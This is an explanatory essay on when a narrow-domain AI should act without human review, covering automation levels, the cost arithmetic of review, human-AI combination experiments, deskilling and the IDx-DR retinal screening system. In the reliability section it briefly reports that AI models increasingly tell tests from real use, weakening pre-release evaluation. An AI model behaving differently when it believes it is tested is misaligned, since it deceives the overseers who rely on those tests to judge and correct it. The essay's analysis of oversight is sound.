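# Copilot or autopilot: when an AI system in a narrow domain should act without human review

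## What copilot and autopilot mean, and the three tests for choosing between them

An AI system can advise a person, who then decides, or it can decide and act by itself. The first kind of system is usually called a copilot, and the second an autopilot. The choice between them is most pressing in narrow tasks, such as reading a photograph of the retina, renewing a prescription or refunding a customer, because the AI may do the work about as well as the person who checks it, and checking takes time and money.

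People who favour fully automating such a task usually argue that the system has proved reliable, its mistakes do little harm, and the task has narrow limits. Before applying these three conditions to a real case, we need to define them, as well as "copilot" and "autopilot".

### One expense claim under three designs

Take a company that repays its staff for business travel. An employee photographs a taxi receipt and uploads it. An AI system reads the amount and the date and compares them with the company's travel rules.

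Under a *copilot* design, the system marks the claim "pay" or "refuse", and a clerk in the accounts department confirms or overrules that decision before any money is paid. Under an *autopilot* design, the system pays or refuses the claim, and the employee has the answer before anyone in accounts has seen it. *Selective automation* mixes the two. The system handles the plain claims and hands the clerk the doubtful ones, such as a faded receipt or a taxi ride that cost 900 euros. Handing over a single case this way is called *escalation*.

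An AI system acts as a copilot in a particular case if a person reviews that case before the decision takes effect, and as an autopilot if no one does. Checking a sample of last month's payments does not turn an autopilot into a copilot, and neither does a right of appeal. Under selective automation, a person reviews some claims but not others, so a company that announces "a human reviews our AI's decisions" tells its staff very little unless it also says which decisions and how many. The names can also mislead, since a crew monitors an airliner's autopilot, and companies sell products called "Copilot" that can also act unattended.

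A second set of terms describes the same designs by the person's role. Prove AI's *Four arrangements, one name* includes these terms, which come from a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. A human is *in the loop* when the AI needs approval to act, *on the loop* when it acts alone and a person can intervene, and *out of the loop* when it acts with full autonomy. The Centre uses *human support* for an AI that recommends actions and leaves a person to carry them out. Human support and human in the loop are both copilots in the sense used here.

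A person on the loop supervises an autopilot, though they are easily mistaken for a reviewer. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, gives the example of a bank whose system blocks suspicious transactions and whose analyst can reverse a block. This is an autopilot because the analyst can correct a mistake only after the customer's card has been declined. More often, the person on the loop monitors overall figures and can stop the whole system, but doesn't look at individual cases.

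Another weakness of "in the loop" is that many people who use the phrase never define which loop they mean, as *Principles into Practice*, a guide on military AI, points out. For example, a finance director who rewrites the travel rules every January could be described as in the loop, even though she plays no part in paying a given taxi fare.

### Where the question comes from

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere controlled remote vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed, and how the operator's work changed with the degree of automation. The MIT group distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where the person hands the whole task to the computer, which may later hand it back.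 In one of their systems, the operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm then ran the routine alone, turning the nut and tugging at it, and strong resistance indicated that the nut was still on.

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the view, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) printed a ten-step version, which *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces. The table paraphrases that version, and its last column shows where the designs defined above fall on the scale.

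| Level | What the computer does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual work |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Copilot |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Copilot |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Copilot |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Copilot |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Depends on whether anyone looks |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Autopilot |
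| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Autopilot |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Autopilot |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Autopilot |

Level 6, which gives a person a limited time to veto an action, is hard to classify. If a clerk has ten minutes to stop a payment but is at lunch, the company pays the claim without review. The system is a copilot for the claims someone gets to and an autopilot for the rest, and only a log of which claims the clerk opened can show how many fall into each group.

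The scale describes designs but includes no advice on choosing one. Critics complained about this, although Sheridan and Verplank never intended the scale as design guidance. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the case that the choice is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the work left for human operators in automated process plants and flight decks. Operators do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails. She argued that automation undermines both monitoring and taking over.

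The operator's attention is the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could effectively watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Checking the machine's decisions is a deeper problem. The plant installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

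Stepping in fails for other reasons. Skills fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called in by an alarm has had no such time. Alarms also come when something has gone wrong, which is when the job takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

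Later research on automation, which Gawron reviews, supports her in part. Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared how people working at five levels of automation performed once the automation failed. Those who had been working manually gave the highest share of correct responses, and those who had been under full automation gave the lowest. The findings on skill loss are less consistent. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006) had instructors rate 110 professional pilots in simulated flight and found weaker manual flying among those who used automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual control and instrument scanning had held up, but their thinking skills had declined, specifically navigating without the flight computer and recognising a failure. If that small study is right, the skills that fade fastest are the ones people need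 to handle escalated cases.

If the reviewer stops paying attention, a copilot design has the same error rate as an autopilot, and the reviewer still has to be paid. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it, makes this more likely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without instructions for each. It describes users who approve one prompt after another until they stop reading them. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence is developers' own accounts of their boredom, so it is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is.

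Selective automation has a similar problem. Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. A clerk who sees only claims with faded receipts or 900-euro taxi fares gradually forgets what an ordinary claim looks like.

Parasuraman and colleagues turned these worries into a procedure. They split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can have its own level of automation. In the expense example, the system may read the receipt, compare it with the rules and make the transfer without help, and still be a copilot, because the clerk makes the decision.

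They then ranked the criteria for choosing a level of automation. The primary criterion is the effect on human performance, which covers mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions are. They based the ranking on the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

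### The three tests

The three tests usually used today are the two criteria that Parasuraman and colleagues ranked second, plus one about limits. They don't include the criterion ranked first. Leaving it out is reasonable when people have no part in the task, but few tasks are like that because somebody receives the escalated cases.

**Reliability** means how well the system does the real task, with the inputs it will meet in use, compared with how well people do the task now. A system's general reputation is not enough to establish this. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities of leading general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at difficult work and fail at something that looks simpler. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes pre-release test results less trustworthy.

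A single accuracy figure is not enough, because a system can make two kinds of error. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 expense claims break the rules. The system catches 45 of them, so its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it catches, is 90%. It clears 931 of the 950 sound claims, so its *specificity*, the share of sound cases (in medicine, healthy patients) it correctly clears, is 98%. A company can usually raise one while lowering the other by changing how readily the system flags claims.

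Whether 90% is good enough depends on how many bad claims the clerks catch. Suppose they catch 92%, and the company decided before the trial that it would accept a loss of up to five percentage points. The system is then *noninferior* if the data rule out a sensitivity below 87%. These data do not, because catching 45 of only 50 bad claims is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 78% to 97%. Small trials of rare events are often inconclusive in this way. Even a good result can stop holding because of *drift*, a change in performance after deployment caused by changes in equipment, users or population. A taxi firm redesigning its receipts is enough to cause drift.

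**Impact** depends on how severe an error is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, and whether anyone notices it. The last factor often gets the least attention. If the system wrongly refuses a claim, the employee complains the same day, but if it wrongly pays one, nobody has a reason to report it, and the same mistake can continue for a year across every department. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industry, where automatic control compensates for a fault and so hides it until it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

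**Scope** means a closed list of the inputs a system may handle and the actions it may take, with a way to hand off everything else. Engineers and regulators call this an *operating domain*. An expenses system, for example, might handle only legible taxi and train receipts under 100 euros. It could either pay a claim or pass it to the clerk, so it could never wrongly refuse one. Datos.gob.es uses the name "human in command" for a similar approach, in which a company decides which customer questions its AI may answer.

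An agent with a narrow job title can still have a broad scope. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures. An agent that "only does expenses" but can open any file and send any email fails the test until someone removes those powers.

### How one published list compares

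Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool*, guidance for office workers who use its AI assistant, lists four criteria. *Repeatability* is whether a task follows the same pattern each time. *Impact* is what happens if the output is wrong. *Error detectability* is how easily someone could spot and correct the mistake. *Time sensitivity* is how much speed matters.

Impact and detectability together make up most of the impact test above. Repeatability is only loosely related to scope, because a weekly report follows a pattern, but the pattern doesn't limit what an agent may touch or provide an exit for unusual weeks. Measured reliability is missing, apart from a checklist line about patterns that AI "can reliably handle". This is because the possible outcomes are automation with human review, human-led work with AI support, and fully human-led work, and the error rate seems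 to matter less if someone reads everything before it goes out. Only one of Microsoft's worked examples is plainly an autopilot: sending routine reminders, where people "monitor outcomes as needed".

Microsoft and Bainbridge disagree about urgent tasks. Microsoft suggests keeping a task human-led when there is no time for review. Bainbridge held that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, because no person can act in time. Microsoft's advice makes sense for a customer email and Bainbridge's for a nuclear reactor, so urgency alone can't determine whether a system should act without review.

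Aalto University's course page *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* raises a question that the three tests don't cover, which is whether a person should have authority over the decision. Students learn to ask how serious an error would be and whether they can reverse it, but also whether the task calls for accountability and whether the output affects someone's rights or opportunities. The course distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves human authority. Even if a machine were so accurate that review was pointless, someone would still have to decide who should have authority, which is partly why some laws reserve certain decisions for people.

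### Hurdles or weights

Lists like these rarely explain how to combine their items. The three tests could all be required, so that a task that fails any of them needs a copilot, or they could be weighed together, so that a strong result on one makes up for a weak result on another.

Microsoft's example of routine reminders supports weighing the tests against each other. An agent can send these reminders without a trial because a wrong one causes only a moment's annoyance. A simple cost calculation allows the same trade-off, since it multiplies the error rate by the cost of an error, and a fall in either offsets a rise in the other.

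That arithmetic works poorly for scope. A company can't infer its error rate on hotel bills from the rate it measured on taxi receipts, so a system with no closed list has no known error rate to multiply. The arithmetic also works poorly for very severe errors. For a process that can fail in seconds, Bainbridge advised making the automatic response reliable whatever the investment, and not building the process if that proved impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

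We can decide between the readings by looking at actual deployments. An autopilot that works acceptably with a mediocre error rate, or runs safely where a mistake could kill someone, would be evidence against treating the tests as hurdles. The hurdle reading would gain support if a system did well on two tests but failed in practice because of the third.

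## Whether a human check is worth having: the costs and the experiments

To decide whether a person should check its AI's work, a company can compare its losses when the AI acts alone with its losses when someone reviews every case first. This comparison requires six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | The AI's error rate |
| d | The share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches |
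| f | The share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer spoils |
| L | The loss when an AI error takes effect |
| M | The loss when the reviewer spoils a correct output |
| k | The cost of one review, including delay |

Without review, the average loss per case is e·L. With review, the company pays k every time. It still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, which cost e·(1−d)·L, and it now also suffers the reviewer's own mistakes, which cost (1−e)·f·M. Subtracting one total from the other shows that review pays when

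e·d·L > k + (1−e)·f·M

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents. The right side is the price of the review plus the damage the reviewer does.

Suppose an AI approves supplier invoices and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer costs $4 per invoice, catches 60% of those errors and wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct decisions. Both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a mistake costs $500, review prevents $3 of losses per invoice but costs about $6.48, including the reviewer's own mistakes, so the company should let the AI act alone. If a mistake costs $50,000, review prevents $300 of losses per invoice and costs $251.50. Review is worth having when a mistake costs more than about $3,800.

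The $50,000 result is sensitive to small changes in f. Of the $251.50, only $4 pays for the reviewer's time, and the other $247.50 is damage from spoiled decisions. If f is 0.6% instead of 0.5%, review costs $301 and is no longer worthwhile, while at 0.1% it costs $53.50 and is well worth having. Estimating f to within a tenth of a percentage point would take roughly 19,000 correct decisions that one person reviewed and another then checked against the truth.

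High stakes alone therefore can't justify a review. When L equals M and both are large, k hardly matters and the stakes cancel out of the inequality, so review is worthwhile only if d/f exceeds (1−e)/e, which is 99 for an AI with a 1% error rate. The invoice reviewer's ratio is 120, which is high enough. But if the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the required ratio rises to 199, and the same reviewer does more harm than good even if the review costs nothing. Review is much easier to justify when the AI's errors are worse than the reviewer's, for example when the AI may miss a cancer and the reviewer may at worst call a healthy woman back for another scan.

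Some errors are also invisible to anyone who reads only the output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. A reader can't tell that the quotation is invented without looking up the judgment. For errors like this, d is close to zero unless the reviewer checks the source, which raises k.

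For an agent that takes many steps, e has to be the error rate of the whole task. Li and colleagues calculate that if each step has a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier steps were right, the chance of getting 13 steps in a row right is about one half.

### What reviewers catch and what they spoil

Real values of d and f are available for breast screening, where many programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. In a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second reader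 whether the marks came from the AI or a person.

In 1,760 readings, the first readers made 446 errors, and the second readers fixed 213 of them, so d was 48%. The second readers also changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones, so f was 5.2%, ten times the figure in the invoice example. Review still raised accuracy because the first readers were wrong a quarter of the time. If the first reader erred in 1% of cases, review with the same d and f would fix 48 errors in every 10,000 cases and create 512.

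That projection is probably too pessimistic. Radiologists would presumably overrule a nearly perfect first reader less often, and a sample with this many cancers may make them more alert than in ordinary screening. The figures also pool human and AI first readers. But a company that assumes its reviewers wrongly change only 0.5% of correct outputs needs evidence for that.

Pooling the figures also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. Second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed, and dismissed 13 of the 316 that first readers had found. The AI had marked all 13. Second readers also cleared 193 of 394 false alarms and raised 55 new ones. Review therefore helped mostly by sparing healthy women a recall. The catch rate also depended heavily on the kind of error. Readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcifications but only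 21% of those about benign masses.

These radiologists reviewed the AI's readings more critically than human ones, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Disclosing who had made the first reading also raised the odds, by about 40%. The researchers had told all four second readers how accurate the AI was and how it tended to fail, which may partly explain the results.

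### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The invoice calculation uses one error rate for every case, but many AI systems can estimate how likely they are to be wrong about a particular one. Call that probability q. The same comparison then applies case by case, and solving it for q gives a threshold:

q* = (k + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

The company should escalate a case when q is above q* and let the AI act when it is below. C. K. Chow published the classic version of this rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input instead of labelling it. In the rule's simplest form, the machine should reject an input when the probability of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The formula above reduces to this ratio, k/L, if the reviewer catches every error and introduces none.

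The threshold for sending a case to review should be much higher when the reviewer is imperfect. If a mistake on an invoice costs $500, a perfect reviewer should see every case with more than a 0.8% chance of error, while the reviewer in the example should see only those above 2.1%. If a mistake costs $50,000, the thresholds are 0.008% and 0.84%. As long as both kinds of mistake cost the same, the imperfect reviewer's threshold never falls below 0.83%, however much money is involved, because a reviewer who spoils one correct decision in 200 would do more harm than good on the cases the AI is surest of.

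Automating the safer cases and reviewing only the riskier ones can also save money where reviewing every case would lose it. Suppose a tenth of the $500 invoices each have an 8% chance of error and the rest have about a 0.2% chance, so the average is still 1%. Reviewing all of them loses about $3.48 per invoice compared with no review. Reviewing only the risky tenth gains $17.70 per invoice reviewed, or $1.77 averaged over all the invoices. AI that clears normal scans and leaves the others to radiologists follows the same logic.

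The rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the cases given a 2% chance of error turn out to be wrong. It also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case, but a blurred document may be unreadable to both the person and the AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people perform at each level of AI confidence. They paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than the AI's 50%. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by agreeing with it.

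The economists then predicted which division of labour would work best and tested it, along with several alternatives, on new participants. The table shows the accuracy of each arrangement and of the AI alone.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified three-level estimate | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
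| The AI where it is confident, people without its estimate elsewhere | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people with its estimate elsewhere | 74.9% |

Selective automation performed best, and both the AI and the people contributed to the result. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because an estimate near 50% contains little information. The gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points and required an average of 20 seconds of human work per statement, or about 21 minutes per additional correct answer. That much work may be reasonable for a newspaper correcting a claim about a public figure and far too much for a website sorting trivia.

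A better AI shrinks the gain further. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Alone, it was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of labour would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These forecasts assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

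### How much evidence a low error rate needs

All of these calculations need a value for e, and a low error rate takes a lot of evidence to establish. Suppose a system handles n independent cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this clean run is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

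So 300 cases without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,700 if there is one error. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a car must be driven to show that it is safe.

Only relevant cases count towards the sample size. To show that an AI misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a hospital needs to test it on about 300 cancers without a miss. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, the hospital would have to screen about 50,000 women.

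The cases also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Three thousand receipts from the same taxi firm may test little more than whether the system can read that firm's receipts. One software fault can cause the same error in every case it affects, whereas a hundred clerks are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at once. Even if the average loss per case is the same, a company can absorb errors spread over time more easily than 10,000 in one day.

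Errors by AI agents seem to cluster as well. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, analysed records of coding agents and of agents doing multi-step tasks, which included 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. In both datasets, a model that accounted for earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. The analysis was exploratory, and the error labels for the coding agents were provisional. A plausible explanation is that the agent reads its own mistaken output and builds on it. If so, 3,000 steps from a few long runs are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate tasks, and a recent error is a good reason to check more closely.

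An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the invoice system's errors cost $100 and the remaining one costs $400,000. The average is still about $500, so the cost formula gives the same answer as before. But with a 1% error rate, the $400,000 error occurs about once in 100,000 invoices, and a trial of 3,000 has only about a 3% chance of including one. The trial would probably put L at $100, when the true figure is about $500.

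The 3/n bound applies only to the period the cases come from. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate an AI when the data shift slowly, but this takes recent cases with known answers. An autopilot doesn't produce these by itself, so someone has to keep checking a sample, even when reviewing every case would be a waste by the formula. Checking 2% of the invoices at $4 each would cost an average of 8 cents across all invoices. The check would do little for any single supplier, but it would give the company a current estimate of e and a chance of noticing drift.

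### When people and AI decide together

Most experiments report whether a person with AI help did better than the person or the AI alone, rather than reporting d and f separately. That comparison reflects the balance between what the person fixes and what they spoil.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports the results as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they did worse, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

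The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the task changed but the interface and the AI's 73% accuracy stayed the same. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. The researchers suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

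In more than 95% of these systems a person made the final decision, so this is mostly evidence about copilots. It doesn't show that copilots are usually a mistake, because the comparison is with whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI, and a company that hasn't measured both can't know which that is. The experiments also varied enormously, and the tasks researchers chose may not resemble ordinary work. The finding about relative ability is more useful. Once a company has shown that its AI beats its staff at a particular decision, giving the staff the final say will probably reduce accuracy, and the company will also have to pay for their time.

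Nearly all the AI in those experiments predated today's systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, this time using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, the combination beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of the better performer by 0.35. The pattern therefore also holds for generative AI, although the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and some extraction errors may remain.

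The newer data also support dividing the work. Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results than other experiments, whether the pair was compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. The earlier analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division, too few to tell whether it helped. The newer finding is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways, and splitting a task into parts isn't quite the same as sending some whole cases to the AI and others to a person. But it is consistent with the fact-checking experiment.

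### Why a perfect reasoner would never be replaced

Adding a person can make an AI's decisions worse, which is odd, because someone who sees the AI's answer and knows how reliable it is could copy it unless they had good reason not to. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this puzzle mathematically. A Bayesian reasoner gives every piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves, and so can't do worse by receiving more of it. If people reasoned this way, a person with AI help would always be at least as accurate as the AI alone, and replacing the person could never improve accuracy.

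A second opinion can help a lot when it draws on different evidence from the first. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, working from independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

In the model, people go wrong by treating agreement with the AI as independent confirmation when it isn't. A doctor and an AI may both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, and the doctor then counts the shadow twice. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. How much it matters depends on the *overlap*, λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

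The model measures the quality of evidence by its precision, τ, which is higher when the evidence is less noisy. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. The expected squared error is 1/(τ₀+τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀+τ_A) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI but neglects the overlap, it is

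1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error the person would make if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero. Setting these expressions equal shows where the best arrangement changes. The table gives the results when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, so τ_A is the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
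|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | τ_A below 1.55 | τ_A above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | τ_A below 0.68 | τ_A from 0.68 to 1.10 | τ_A above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | τ_A below 1 | Never | τ_A above 1 |

With low overlap, even a weak AI helps the person, and the AI has to be much better than the person before it should act alone. With high overlap, assistance is never the best choice, and the company should use either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. In every row, letting the AI act alone eventually becomes the best choice if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

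The model leaves out the cost of the person's time. A perfect Bayesian would overrule the AI only when doing so reduced the expected loss, so in the cost formula the losses prevented would always be at least as large as the damage done. Each review would still cost k, though. If an AI makes one trivial error in 10,000 cases, a $4 review of each case isn't worthwhile, however well the reviewer reasons. Automation can therefore cost less overall even when the reviewer reasons perfectly, but it can be more accurate only when the reviewer reasons poorly.

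People seem to combine information poorly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy was measured against the pooled opinion of five senior radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Confident predictions improved diagnoses, but uncertain ones made them worse. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, which is the mistake Amin and colleagues assume. Given these mistakes, the best policy sent most patients to either a radiologist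 alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

The fact-checkers made a different mistake. Their judgements overlapped little with the AI's, and they gave its estimates only slightly too little weight, but they were far too confident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. So the broad condition for automation to win held in both experiments, but correlation neglect explains only the radiologists' results. Training that shows people which evidence the AI has already used might therefore help radiologists, but it would do little for people who are overconfident in their own information.

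The breast-screening study is harder to classify. The AI was 74.0% accurate alone, and the radiologists who acted as first readers averaged 84.5% without help. When second readers reviewed the AI's marks, the final decisions were 80.8% accurate, better than the AI but worse than the first readers. In the meta-analysis, people who were better than the AI usually gained from it. The model may explain the exception. Both readers worked from the same images, without earlier mammograms, which could mean high overlap, and a weak AI with high overlap belongs in the "person alone" column. But Sossavi and colleagues didn't measure the second readers' unaided accuracy, so that group may simply have been less accurate than the first.

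### What assistance does to skill

So far d has been a fixed number, but a reviewer's ability may change after months of working with an AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software acts as a copilot, marking possible growths on the screen while the doctor decides what to do about them.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at procedures done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

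Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some or all of the fall. The review found no other study that directly measured this kind of skill loss. Researchers in Norway have since run a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which tracks how often doctors find polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so the Polish figures aren't settled.

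If the effect is real, keeping a person in charge of every decision doesn't preserve that person's skill. The Polish doctors had made all the decisions themselves and still found less when the software was off. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, which is one way the loss of skill could start. The reduced effort did little damage to their judgement, but the experiment lasted under an hour for most people, so it doesn't show what would happen over years in a job.

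A loss of this size would reverse the invoice calculation. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, reviewing the $50,000 invoices would prevent $237 of losses but still cost $251.50. A company that measured d only when it introduced the AI would miss the decline and keep paying for the reviews.

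## Screening for diabetic eye disease without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, but treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to the disease each year.

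In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for retinopathy. It was the first medical AI the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore.

### One visit

A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs each eye twice with a desktop camera. One photograph is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. In the trial that led to authorisation, the operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.

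One algorithm checks the photographs' focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If they aren't good enough, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the patient gets eyedrops that widen the pupils, and the operator has three more tries. In the trial, 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

A second algorithm then looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them to report whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy. A positive result also covers macular oedema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina.

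Under the FDA's decision, copied in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the clinic should refer a patient with a positive result to an eye specialist immediately and encourage a patient with a negative result to repeat the test later, usually after a year. If the system can't produce a result, the clinic must retest or refer the patient, because a cataract or severe retinopathy may be spoiling the photographs.

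This is selective automation. The system decides alone who needs a specialist, and a negative result stands without anyone checking the photographs. The clinic's doctor passes on the result without reviewing them. A person examines patients with a positive result before any treatment, and should also examine those whose images are still unreadable after a retest. Radiology systems that clear only normal images divide the work in a similar way. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, estimate that 85% to 90% of the people screened may never meet a retinal specialist.

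### What the trial measured

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care clinics between January and July 2017. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and held the results until the end, so the company couldn't alter either.

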